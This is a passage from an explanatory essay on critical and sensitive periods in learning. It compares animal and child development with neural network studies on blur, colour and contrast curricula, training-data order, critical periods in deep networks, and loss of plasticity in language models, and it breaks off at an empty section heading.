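In *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions* (2020), the psychologist Alison Gopnik argues that a long, protected childhood evolved as a time for exploration, letting people try out a broad range of ideas before they have to pursue practical goals. Other young animals also play and seek out new things. Frankenhuis and Panchanathan's first model (2011) had a similar logic, in that its organisms could not gather cues and build traits at the same time, and the best policy was to gather cues first.

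Computer scientists use a comparable method called simulated annealing, named after the slow cooling of metal. A program that always moves to the best nearby solution can get stuck on a mediocre one, so it makes many random moves at first and fewer later. A "temperature", T, sets the amount of randomness. For a learner deciding between two options, a common formula is:

chance of choosing the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

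Here d is the difference in expected reward. If d is 1, a learner with a temperature of 2 chooses the better option 62 per cent of the time, and one with a temperature of 0.2 does so more than 99 per cent of the time.

In 2023 Anna Giron and colleagues tested the comparison with 281 people aged 5 to 55, who searched for rewards in a game. Choices became less random with age, but people of different ages also differed in how far they generalised from one reward to similar options and in how strongly they sought out options they knew little about. All three changed quickly in childhood and levelled off towards adulthood. Development therefore looked more like tuning several settings at once than lowering a single temperature.

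The comparison with cooling may explain why children seek more varied experience than adults, but not why a kitten cannot recover from having an eye closed early in life. The study compared different people at each age and measured how they searched, not how lastingly experience changed their brains. A person can explore little and still remember what they find. A program can also raise its temperature again when conditions change, so cooling alone does not make early learning permanent.

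### A learner without input

Depriving a learner of input is a useful test because the theories predict different results.

| Theory | Plasticity during deprivation | Learning once input arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Maturational account | Falls at the usual age | Poor if the input comes after closure |
| Bayesian account | Stays high, because the learner is still uncertain | As rapid as in a young learner |
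| Entrenchment | Stays high, unless the circuit learns something else | As rapid as in a young learner, with the same exception |
| Exploration that cools with age | Search narrows at the usual age | The learner tries fewer alternatives |

Kittens reared in the dark and finches raised without a tutor stay plastic for longer than usual, as the Bayesian account and entrenchment predict. Likewise, Japanese macaques that see no faces do not go through the usual perceptual narrowing for faces. In Stamps and Krishnan's 2017 models, plasticity generally declined, and the main exception was individuals reared without any cues, whose plasticity stayed high.

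Taken literally, though, the Bayesian account wrongly predicts that an animal deprived of experience will stay ready to learn indefinitely. In the earlier example, a learner that has observed nothing should give its first observation a weight of 1/2 at any age. If the quantity has been drifting for 100 steps, the learner's uncertainty has doubled and the weight should be 2/3. But in real animals, plasticity in the visual cortex eventually declines even in darkness, and chicks that have seen nothing to imprint on lose the ability within days unless they receive a thyroid hormone.

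The step-by-step models suggest why waiting might not help. A bird that first hears a tutor shortly before it must breed has little time to build a song, no matter how uncertain it is about what to sing. Natural selection could therefore favour a timer that experience can delay but not stop.

Drug experiments also show that the brain does not time closure by measuring its uncertainty directly. Diazepam cancelled the effect of darkness on the critical period in mice, although it gave them no information about the visual world. Normally, light would strengthen inhibition as the animal learned to see, so strong inhibition would be a fairly reliable sign that it had received the input it needed. This combination of experience and a biological programme can also explain a sharper closure than gradual learning or entrenchment would produce.

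Deprivation can do harm as well as delay closure. Frankenhuis and Walasek cite evidence that deprivation can speed up synapse loss and limit myelin growth in children. Deaf people who started their first language late also learned it poorly, although they had little to unlearn. Later learning depends on earlier layers, which could explain this. People who perceive handshapes less sharply may have to learn grammar from signs they process more slowly or less accurately.

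## Do the limits of a young learner help it learn?

Newborn babies see a blurred, almost colourless world, and young children can hold only a few words in mind at once. In 1982 the psychologists Gerald Turkewitz and Patricia Kenny proposed that such limits help infants learn. The senses begin to work in a fixed order, with touch before hearing and hearing before sight, so each can develop before the next starts to compete with it. Weak senses also leave an infant with less information to organise. A baby who sees only nearby objects clearly, for example, can learn how their sizes compare before having to learn that distant objects look smaller.

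Experiments on birds give this idea some support. Around 1990 Robert Lickliter exposed bobwhite quail to patterned light shortly before they hatched, when they would normally be in the dark. The chicks later used sight earlier than usual to recognise a mother quail, but responded less to her call alone. The light may have disturbed their development in some other way, so the result does not show that darkness helps by simplifying what a chick has to learn.

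A *curriculum* is an order of experience, or a staged change in the learner, that affects what is finally learned. A parent who speaks to a baby in short sentences is ordering the baby's experience. A baby who can remember only a few words at a time gets a similar effect from its own limited memory, even if everyone nearby speaks normally. The distinction is not always clear in practice. Poor infant vision is a limit in the learner, but researchers usually imitate it in an artificial network by degrading the training images. Infants also influence their own experience. Ayzenberg and Behrmann, in *Development of visual object recognition*, list both blurry vision and infants' selection of useful views of objects among the constraints that support early learning.

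A network trained on blurred images and then sharp ones may outperform a network trained only on sharp images simply because it was trained on both kinds. To show that the order matters, researchers also need to train a network on the same images in a different order, with the same amount of training.

### Short sentences and short memories

Elissa Newport, who also studied late learners of American Sign Language (ASL), proposed in 1990 that children learn language better than adults because they take in less of it at a time. This became known as the "less is more" hypothesis.

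Many words and signs consist of smaller meaningful parts. In an ASL verb, the handshape may show what kind of object is moving, and the movement may show its path. If a sign and its meaning each have three parts, any combination of the sign's parts might express any combination of the meaning's parts. There are seven combinations of each, so an adult who remembers everything has 49 possible pairings to consider. A child who remembers one part of the sign and one part of the meaning has only one. That pairing will often be wrong, but over many signs the correct pairings should recur most often. As evidence, Newport reported that late learners often used a complex sign as a fixed whole, even where one part should have changed, whereas young children tended to leave parts out.

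In 1993 the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman tested a similar idea with a small network that read sentences word by word and predicted each next word, using a memory of earlier words. Some sentences were complex, such as "the boy who the dogs chase runs", in which the last verb agrees with a noun several words back. When Elman trained the network on simple and complex sentences together from the start, it did not learn the complex ones. It succeeded when he began with simple sentences and gradually added complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he erased its memory after every three or four words at first, then gradually lengthened the interval. Limiting the memory is closer to Newport's proposal, because children hear complex sentences from birth.

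Douglas Rohde and David Plaut reached the opposite conclusion in 1999. Their networks learned complex sentences when trained on the full mixture from the start, and starting with simple sentences often made them perform worse. The disadvantage grew when the artificial language was made more like English by restricting which nouns go with which verbs. These restrictions help show which noun a distant verb belongs to, and a network that starts with simple sentences has less time to learn from them.

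Rohde and Plaut traced much of the difference to Elman's very small starting weights. When every weight is close to zero, a unit gives nearly the same output whatever word arrives, so the network's errors give little information about which weights to change. Networks with larger starting weights did not have this problem, and they learned relations between neighbouring words before distant ones even without limits on their memory. Elman's result therefore shows that starting small can help a network overcome poor initial weights, but not that it is necessary for learning complex grammar.

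The human evidence is also hard to reconcile with "less is more". If a smaller memory helped, the ability to learn a language should decline as memory improves throughout childhood, yet Hartshorne and colleagues estimated that it stays constant until about 17. Memory capacity is also unlikely to explain why deaf people who already knew English learned ASL so much better than those who began it at the same ages with hardly any language. Small memories may still help children to find the parts of words, but they do not explain the main effects of age.

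### Blurred images before sharp ones

Children treated for cataracts often have lasting trouble telling faces apart by the arrangement of their features. The usual explanation is that they missed a critical period for learning about faces. *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity* (Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues, 2018) suggested instead that these children's first vision is too sharp. In a very blurred picture, a small patch contains almost no information, so a learner has to combine light and dark areas across the whole face. Someone who starts with sharp vision can rely on small details and may never learn to do this.

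One test of the idea used a convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition network whose first units each respond to a small patch of the image. When the network trained on blurred faces and then sharp ones, these units came to combine information over larger areas. The network also recognised faces better across a range of blur than networks trained only on sharp faces, only on blurred faces, or on sharp faces followed by blurred ones.

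Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated this experiment and added a network trained on a mix of blurred and sharp faces throughout. This network did better than the one trained on blurred faces first. On fully sharp faces, the network that started with blurred faces did worse than one that was never trained on them.

Katzhendler and Weinshall then reasoned that adults still see distant objects in little detail, so the later stage of training should contain both blurred and sharp images. They trained one network on this mixture for 500 passes through the data. They trained another on blurred images for 250 passes, then on the mixture for 500. The extra training made the second network less accurate. Its units combined information over larger areas, but this did not help it with unfamiliar faces or indoor scenes either. Vogelsang and colleagues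 defended their view in *Response to Katzhendler and Weinshall* (2019), but in these simulations the variety of the images explains the benefit better than their order.

The explanation also fits some of the children poorly. Many of those with lasting face-recognition problems had surgery in their first year. Infants treated that early may have more mature retinas than newborns, but their measured vision is at first no sharper.

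Early blur is even less certain to help with recognising objects. In *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*, Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) trained networks on images from 1,000 categories, adding finer detail in stages. Accuracy on the blurriest images fell to zero as soon as the second stage began. When they kept some blurred images in every later stage, accuracy on the blurriest ones reached 32 per cent, but accuracy on sharp images was 51 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for a network trained only on sharp images.

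Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) found much the same in *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*. Networks that went from blurred to sharp images improved only slightly at recognising blurred objects, while networks that saw both kinds throughout came close to human performance. But even these networks did not learn to use an object's overall layout. When grey squares hid parts of each picture, they did no better than networks trained only on sharp images.

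Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear images*, found that networks trained on faces kept their preference for coarse patterns after the images became sharp, whereas networks trained on objects gradually shifted to finer detail. This difference may depend on what later training rewards. If coarse patterns are enough to identify a face, further training does little to shift a network away from them. This is a useful form of entrenchment, in which an early strategy persists because it still works. In a brain, the early loss of plasticity in basic visual areas might also preserve such a strategy, even when fine detail would offer a quicker solution.

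Jinsi, Henderson and Tarr (2023) report a more positive result in *Early experience with low-pass filtered images facilitates visual category learning*. Their networks classified everyday objects more accurately if the images started blurred and sharpened over the first 50 passes. These networks also did better when they later learned finer categories, such as types of bird. But the benefit appeared only when all the images were grey, and it shrank when the researchers adjusted the learning rate during training, which they suggest may have left little room for improvement. Prolonged early blur can also do lasting harm to a network.

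### Grey before colour

Infants' colour vision is poor for the first few months, but children who gain their sight late can see colours well as soon as surgeons remove their cataracts. Vogelsang, Vogelsang and colleagues tested ten such children from India months or years after surgery (*Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues*, 2024). The children recognised far fewer objects in black-and-white pictures than in colour ones, while sighted children of the same age did about equally well with both.

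MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* reports what happened when the researchers then trained networks on different sequences of images. A network trained on grey images and then coloured ones recognised both kinds well. A network trained only on coloured images did badly on grey ones, and one trained on coloured images first and grey ones afterwards also did worse on grey images than the network that started with them.

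The reversed order makes this stronger evidence than most of the blur studies. Recent training usually influences a network most, so the network that ended with grey images should have done better on them. Instead, the network that began with grey images had learned to rely on brightness, and it changed little when training switched to coloured images because that strategy already worked. A random mixture of grey and coloured images would still be a useful comparison, since mixtures did well in the blur studies.

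The evidence from the children is now in doubt. Wallis and Martin (2025), in *No evidence that late-sighted individuals rely more on color for object recognition*, reanalysed the original data. Some of the sighted children got nearly every picture right, so colour could hardly raise their scores. To allow for this, Wallis and Martin compared odds, the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A rise from 50 to 55 per cent increases the odds from 1 to about 1.2, but a rise from 90 to 95 per cent increases them from 9 to 19. On this scale, colour helped the two groups about equally. Depending on the statistical assumptions, the data were 3 to 33 times more probable if colour helped both groups equally than if it did not.

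Odds are a better scale than percentages when some scores are close to the maximum. The children who gained sight late recognised fewer grey pictures, but this may be because they find recognition harder in general, not because they depend especially on colour. The network result does not rely on the data from these children, but without that data it has much less bearing on human development.

### Contrast and the shapes of objects

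People identify objects mainly by shape, whereas networks tend to rely on texture. Researchers measure this with pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Of the answers that match either the shape or the texture, they calculate the percentage that match the shape. Adults score about 96 per cent, and most networks score between 20 and 40 per cent.

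In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025), Lu, Thorat and colleagues combined measurements of human vision from birth to age 25 into a training schedule in which images gradually gained detail, colour and faint contrasts. With 1.5 million training images, the share of choices that followed shape rose from 34 to 83 per cent in their main version, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 4.3 percentage points. In a version that moved through the early stages faster, the share was 70 per cent and accuracy rose from 63 to 65 per cent.

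The researchers also let only some aspects of vision develop during training, while the rest were adult from the start.

| What developed during training | Choices that followed shape |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 34 per cent |
| Sharpness | 41 per cent |
| Sharpness and colour | 44 per cent |
| Contrast | 73 per cent |
| All three | 85 per cent |

Each figure in the table comes from a single trained network, but the effect of contrast is large. Strong contrasts tend to mark the outline and main parts of an object, while weak ones often belong to its texture. A learner that cannot detect weak contrasts therefore has to use shape. Blurring removes fine detail but leaves faint, coarse patterns, which may be why blur alone had so little effect in other studies.

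Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of order by shuffling the same levels of sharpness, contrast and colour in time. After the first 20 simulated months, the network that followed the human order relied on shape markedly more than the shuffled one. The variety of images and the amount of training were the same, so they cannot explain the difference. However, in the main version the images reach adult quality only at the end of training, so the experiment does not show how long the preference for shape would last if the network kept learning from clear images.

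Lu and colleagues add that early limits may suit humans better than a lifelong mixture of good and bad vision. An infant can survive with poor vision because its parents look after it, but an adult whose vision blurred at random times would be in danger. A random mixture is a good control for the effect of order, but vision like that may never have been able to evolve.

### What infants see and hear

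As babies learn to sit, crawl and walk, what they see becomes more varied and moves faster, which creates another curriculum. In 2023 Saber Sheybani and colleagues trained networks on video from cameras that infants had worn on their heads, varying the order of the recordings by the infants' age. Networks that started with the youngest infants' video did best on later visual tasks. The researchers attributed the benefit to the slowness and simplicity of what young infants see. The order mattered even though the researchers had not blurred the images or changed the network, so an infant's limited movement, and not only its limited eyesight, may help it learn.

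Hearing may begin in a similar way. The mother's body and the fluid around a fetus muffle high-pitched sounds, so the fetus mainly hears the rhythm and melody of speech, which unfold over longer periods than most consonants. MIT News reports that in 2022 the group behind the colour study simulated this experience. Networks that first received only low-frequency sounds did better on tasks that require combining sound over a longer time, such as recognising a speaker's emotion. The explanation is the same as for blur, except that the network learns to use long stretches of sound instead of large areas of an image.

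Premature infants lose this protection early. The US National Eye Institute, which funded the 2018 study of blur, suggests they might benefit from a longer period of muffled sound. So far this proposal rests on simulations and an analogy with vision.

### Ordering text for language models

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. During pretraining, the long first stage, they usually see this text in roughly random order. In the BabyLM challenges, which began in 2023, researchers train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a child encounters by early adolescence. Many entrants in the first challenge ordered text from easy to hard, but the organisers found that this rarely gave consistent gains. In the second, models trained with more computation tended to score higher, so a curriculum that adds training can seem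 more useful than it is. The 2025 rules limited entries to ten passes through the data.

Larger models can benefit from ordered training text, but the benefit depends on the learning rate. Kairong Luo and colleagues reported in 2025 that putting the best text last worked better than random order when the learning rate stayed constant. The advantage shrank under the usual schedule because the rate was falling when the model reached the best text.

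Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, looked for text that matters more at some stages of training than at others. Across 18 pretraining runs, they estimated how far each piece of text moved a model's weights towards their final values. Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, while scientific and technical text contributed relatively more later. These results don't establish that a model should be taught literature first, because the final weights depend on the order in which the model received the text. Testing whether another order works better would require training models on reordered text.

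Some of the clearest recent gains come from training a model first on data other than ordinary language. In 2025 Michael Hu and colleagues began by briefly training a model on formal languages, which are sets of symbol sequences that follow exact rules, such as closing every opened bracket. The model then reached the same prediction error on English with about a third less training data.

In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) tested whether such data has to come first. Their models learned to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. If a sequence adds A, adds B, removes one item and adds C, the stack contains A and C. The models then learned from ordinary text, and finally practised questions that need several facts in sequence, such as where the director of a certain film was born.

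The stack training added only about 1 per cent to the pretraining data. It raised scores on one set of questions by up to 3.9 points on a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer, even though the models did not get better at predicting ordinary text. The gains were concentrated in questions where each step depended on the previous one. Training on a queue, in which the first item added is the first removed, did not help, so the benefit depended on what the models learned from the stack and not just on practice before the text.

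Shinnick and colleagues found smaller gains when they moved the same stack training to a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through pretraining, and no average gain when they moved it to after pretraining. Late stack training might have disrupted what the models had learned about language, but a model trained on stacks a quarter of the way through still had most of its ordinary text to come, so it had time to recover. This makes it more likely that training on stacks first has a real advantage. The benefit also lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text.

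These models were small, with 135 million and 360 million weights, although Shinnick and colleagues cite gains from other abstract data in a model with 1.3 billion. The result shows that an early task can prepare a network for later ones, much as an early first language seems to prepare people to learn another. It differs from starting small in Elman's sense, because a stack is not a simplified form of English and the models' memories did not grow.

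### Testing the idea in infants

The preference for shape, the robustness to missing colour and the gain from stack training hold up best when compared with training on the same material in another order. Differences in total data or computing cannot easily explain these benefits. The results from infant video point the same way. The benefits of blur alone for object recognition usually do not hold up in this comparison, and neither do those of starting with short sentences. Even the successful cases show only that early limits could help an infant, because networks learn from far more labelled examples than a baby does and in a different way.

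Stronger evidence would come from changing one limit in infants while leaving the rest of their development alone. Premature babies are perhaps the most practical group to study. Hospitals could randomly assign them to hear either voices muffled as in the womb or the same voices unfiltered until their due date, for the same number of hours and at the same loudness. If the simulations are right, the babies who heard muffled voices should later be better at recognising emotion from tone of voice. Matching the loudness is important because a quieter ward might help babies for other reasons, such as better sleep.

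A trial of colour could involve children who have cataract surgery late. For the first few weeks after surgery, some would wear filters that remove most colour, and others would wear filters that dim the light by the same amount without removing colour. The trial would need many more than ten children, and pictures hard enough that few children score close to the maximum.

Early blur would be the hardest to test. Infants who have cataracts removed already need lenses to focus, so doctors could in principle sharpen their vision in steps. But unfocused vision in infancy can cause amblyopia, and few doctors would risk that for a benefit that has not appeared reliably in neural networks.

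## Do artificial networks have critical periods?

Training a network on blurred images before sharp ones rarely helps it recognise objects, and if the blur continues long enough, it does lasting harm. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) first reported this harm and described it as a critical period. Artificial networks have no PV cells or perineuronal nets, so the result suggests that a critical period can arise from learning alone.

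### Blur, flips and noise

Achille and colleagues trained a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed the fine detail. They switched to clear images after a number of passes through the data that varied between runs, then always trained for another 160 passes. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 passes, the trained network made up to three times as many errors as one that had seen only clear images.

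They also blurred the images for just 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began around pass 30, when accuracy normally rises quickly. It did little or no harm if it began after accuracy had levelled off.

Neither turning the images upside down nor shuffling the category labels had a lasting effect. Both changes leave edges and textures intact, so the network's early layers can probably keep most of what they have learned. Replacing every image with random noise did some harm, but less than blur, because blur trains the network to classify images without fine detail while noise contains no information about photographs. Achille and colleagues compare the noise result to dark rearing, which prolongs the critical period in cats.

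### The rise and fall of Fisher information

To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured the *Fisher information* of their weights. A weight has high Fisher information if a tiny change to it noticeably alters the probabilities that the network gives to its possible answers. An engineer could remove a weight that has none, since changing it slightly doesn't affect those probabilities.

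For a single weight w, the definition is:

F = average of (d log p / dw)²

Here p is the probability the network gives to an answer, and the average is over all training images and all possible answers, with each answer weighted by its probability. Suppose a network has one weight, w, and two possible answers, and gives one of them probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w)). Then F = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the two answers are equally likely (p = 0.5) and about 0.01 when one is nearly certain (p = 0.99).

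Achille and colleagues added up this quantity over all the weights. The total rose steeply early in training, then fell once accuracy was improving only slightly. The network's sensitivity to blur rose and fell at about the same times. They interpret this to mean that the network first forms strong connections and then discards redundant ones, after which it can no longer reorganise.

The distribution of Fisher information across layers supports this. In normal training, the middle layers held most of it. Early blur shifted it towards the top layers, which combine information from the whole image. If the blur was removed early enough, some of it moved back, but after a long period of blur the middle layers remained underdeveloped.

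The link between Fisher information and sensitivity is still only a correlation, because the experiments did not change Fisher information directly to test whether sensitivity also changed. Fisher information can also fall because a network has become confident in its answers, as the example with one weight shows.

### How permanent is the harm?

The learning rate offers a simpler explanation for part of the effect. In the main experiments, Achille and colleagues multiplied it by 0.97 after every pass through the data, so after 100 passes it had fallen to about a twentieth of its starting value. A network trained for a long time on blurred images therefore took only small steps when it was later trained on clear ones. To check this, they repeated the experiment with a fixed rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one. But they fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual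 starting value, so the network could never take large steps.

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the harm from early training on blurred images, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the images became clear. This almost closed the gap in accuracy. Higher restarting rates gave better recovery, and restarting below the schedule's current rate made the harm worse. Pawlak also trained networks first on only 1,000 clear images. This impaired later learning even more than blur did, but resetting the rate removed the impairment completely.

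By the definitions used for animals, this is closer to a sensitive period than a critical one, because a network can recover if its weights are allowed to change enough. However, large weight changes may work poorly for narrower problems. When Pawlak degraded the images in only some categories, the networks later confused those categories with others, and resetting the learning rate helped less.

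### Two eyes and one target

A very small network can show how early experience has a lasting effect while the learning rate stays the same. Suppose that two eyes receive the same signal and pass it along separate paths, each with two weights in a row. The strength of path 1 is a₁b₁, that of path 2 is a₂b₂, and the network should learn a total strength of 1. Its error is:

e = 1 − a₁b₁ − a₂b₂

Training changes a₁ in proportion to b₁e and b₁ in proportion to a₁e, and does the same for path 2. If all four weights start at 0.1, each path starts with a strength of 0.01. With both eyes open, the paths strengthen equally until each reaches 0.5, where the error is zero.

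Now suppose that eye 2 stays shut until path 1 has reached a strength of 1. When eye 2 opens, path 2 still has a strength of 0.01. The error is only −0.01, so there is almost nothing left to correct and path 2 stays weak. This is the simplest form of entrenchment. The network still gives the right output unless it has to rely on eye 2, much as amblyopia may go unnoticed until someone covers the good eye.

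Even a short closure of eye 2 has a lasting effect, because the two paths grow by the same percentage while both eyes are open, which preserves path 1's early lead. If eye 2 opens when path 1 has reached only 0.1, path 1 ends at about 0.91 and path 2 at about 0.09.

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied larger networks of this kind. In a linear network, each unit just adds up its weighted inputs, so extra layers do not let the network compute anything new, but they do change how it learns. If the weights along a path are equal, a path of strength k with D layers grows at a rate proportional to:

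e × k^(2 − 2/D)

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so a weak path grows as fast as a strong one. With two layers the exponent is 1, and with four it is 1.5, so the stronger path gains an increasing advantage. The table shows the final strengths if eye 2 opens when path 1 has reached 0.1 and path 2 is still at 0.01.

| Layers in each path | Final strength of path 1 | Final strength of path 2 |
|---|---|---|
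| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

Kleinman and colleagues found the same trend in simulations with up to 13 layers. They also trained a four-layer network on a task with several features of different strengths, and shut one path for 150 passes. When they shut it at the start, the open path learned all the features. Shutting it midway affected only the weaker features, which the network had not yet learned, and shutting it late affected none.

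Late closure had no effect at all partly because of how the model represented a shut eye. The shut path stopped learning, but its existing output still counted towards the total, so no new error arose. If shutting eye 2 instead removed its signal, closing it after both paths had reached 0.5 would make path 1 grow to 1. Once eye 2 reopened, the paths would settle at about 0.67 and 0.33. Late closure would then do some harm, though still much less than early closure.

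The model also reproduces a result that R. W. Guillery published in 1972. He closed one eye of young animals and damaged a small part of the other eye's retina. The closed eye later kept its influence only in the part of the visual field that the damaged patch would have served. Likewise, when Kleinman and colleagues prevented the open path from learning one feature, the path that had been shut learned that feature and no others. This supports the idea that a closed eye loses its influence through competition.

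In a different task, early training harmed the final result as well as the division of labour when the later data were too sparse to correct its effects. The networks had to fill in the missing entries of a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, first for a table built from ten underlying patterns and then for one built from five. Long training on the first table made networks with two or three layers worse at completing the second when they were given only 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. With 3,000 or more, it did not harm the three-layer network. Starting with a simpler table did no harm either. A network with one layer was unaffected, but only because it could not work out missing entries at all.

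### One language after another

Two studies of networks that learn one language and then another seem to disagree about whether early experience has a lasting effect. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* trained text models on German or Finnish and then on English, with 600 million tokens of each. Other models had the same total exposure to each language but learned both together from the start. The models that started English late predicted it at least as well as these models did, and they almost completely forgot their first language. Increasing the training from 6 to 48 passes through each language did not create an age effect.

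The researchers then added a penalty for changing weights that mattered to the first language, as measured by Fisher information. The models now kept much of their first language but learned English badly. A stronger penalty preserved more of the first language and made the models learn less of the second. These effects resemble those in people, but the researchers had imposed the loss of plasticity.

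Plantinga and colleagues used speech instead of text, and their networks relearned a lost language 14 per cent faster than networks new to it learned it. They were also about 13 per cent faster than networks that had switched from a different first language, so having any earlier language could not explain the advantage. The traces of the lost language were in the lowest 4 of the 12 layers that process sound. When the researchers swapped the lowest layers with those of a network that had known only the second language, most of the advantage disappeared.

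These results are compatible because the studies measured different things. In both, the networks lost the use of their first language and learned the second well. Plantinga's networks reached 93.6 per cent accuracy in their second language, compared with 93.7 per cent for networks that had learned only that language. The text study did not measure how quickly its models could relearn the first language, so it could have missed similar traces. After the switch, scores on English tests that included further training fell less than scores on tests without it, which hints that some traces remained.

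The kind of input may also matter. A speech network has to learn the features in its lowest layers from raw sound, and those it learns for German may remain useful for French. A text model receives words already divided into tokens, so it has less low-level structure to learn.

Neither study found a critical period in the strict sense. Human adoptees show similar traces, and Plantinga and colleagues argue that these can form without a loss of plasticity. Showing that early exposure is special would also require giving networks the same exposure later in training and finding that it left a weaker trace. On average, the trace was strongest after 5,000 to 6,700 training steps in the first language, then began to shrink with longer exposure.

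The text study also has limits. Its researchers restarted the learning rate for the second language, as engineers usually do, and this may have restored plasticity the models would otherwise have lost. They also suggest that their models had enough spare capacity to avoid the entrenchment seen in the tiny networks of earlier decades.

### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, even if its early data were good. Researchers call this *loss of plasticity*. It differs from forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned but may still learn new things quickly. The text models that replaced German with English forgot a great deal but remained plastic.

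Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They trained networks on long series of tasks in image recognition and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. With standard training methods, deep networks gradually got worse at learning new tasks, until they learned no better than a shallow network.

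Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained each model on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so that Vietnamese was always new to the model being tested.

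At first, practice in other languages helped most models learn Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn it more slowly. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million parameters. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a formula to its onset:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks a model trains on before the decline begins, and P is its number of parameters, excluding the token embedding table. Doubling a model's size lets it train on about 77 per cent more text before declining, so a model trained on twice as much text would need to be more than twice as large to avoid the decline.

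The formula describes when the decline outweighs the benefit of practice, not when plasticity starts to fall. Larger models gained more from practice, which could explain part of the delay. The effects were also small. The largest model's best score for learning Vietnamese was less than 2 per cent better than its score after the first cycle.

Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they learned all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt switches between languages cannot fully explain the decline. A falling learning rate cannot fully explain it either, because the rate stayed constant after a short warm-up. The cause is still unknown. In one model, over 95 per cent of the units in one layer had become nearly inactive, but the number of such units did not grow steadily in the model that lost the most plasticity.

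### Too much training

After pretraining, engineers usually *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pretraining can make the fine-tuned model worse. According to a summary by Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, models with one billion parameters did worse after fine-tuning if they had been pretrained on more than 2 trillion tokens, while models with seven billion parameters showed no consistent decline at that length. The formula above fits both findings, since it predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for the one-billion-parameter models and about 9 trillion for the seven-billion-parameter models, although it is based on much smaller models.

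Overtraining may involve forgetting as well as loss of plasticity. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that the longer a model is pretrained, the more its scores on other tasks drop after fine-tuning. A model could therefore score worse overall because fine-tuning damages its existing abilities, even if it learns the new task well.

Fine-tuning can also go on too long. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions for either 2 or 32 passes, then applied reinforcement learning. Before the reinforcement learning, the model trained for 32 passes solved slightly more problems at the first attempt (15.8 per cent against 15.2), but it improved much less afterwards. It had come to give nearly all the probability to a single next token, which left few alternatives for the rewards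 to strengthen.

The researchers partly reversed the loss by averaging the overtrained model's weights with those from before fine-tuning and resetting the units that contributed most to its overconfidence. Reinforcement learning then worked better again.

### Early data and model size

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, argue that early data can use up capacity a small model needs later. In their simplest experiments, networks first learned to match images with random labels and then learned the correct ones. Small networks were less accurate at the end than networks of the same size that had started with the correct labels. The difference almost vanished in large networks, which also tended to use different units for the two tasks, whereas small networks had to reuse the same ones.

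Next they trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and one billion parameters. For the first half of training, the models received English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish. The second half was three-quarters English and one-quarter the other material. At every size, models that started with something other than English predicted English less well at the end than those that started with it.

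However, English made up 87.5 per cent of training for the models that started with it, compared with 37.5 per cent for the others. Harwani and Zheng say that each half of training was largely long enough for learning to level off, but the billion-parameter model received only about 1.4 billion bytes of text, little more than one byte per parameter. More English might have made it better at English, whatever the order. The text models that learned German or Finnish before English had equal exposure in every order and showed no such harm. The experiments with random labels are better evidence, because the later stage was four times as long as the first.

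Harwani and Zheng reduced the harm by mixing some English into the first half of training. This also increased the total amount of English, but the models improved on the two kinds of data combined, so any loss on the other material did not fully offset the gain in English.

Model size affects forgetting too. In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained a model with 11.5 million parameters on web text. By step 925, it had learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" rather than "he", and it got 94 per cent of such test items right. By step 3,500 it got almost none right, although the text still contained evidence for the rule. The model's general tendency to write "he" had grown stronger and displaced the rule. Among public models, the same loss was greatest in the smallest and absent at 410 million parameters. The model forgot the rule during ordinary training, but this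 does not show that it had become slower to learn.

### A closure imposed by engineers

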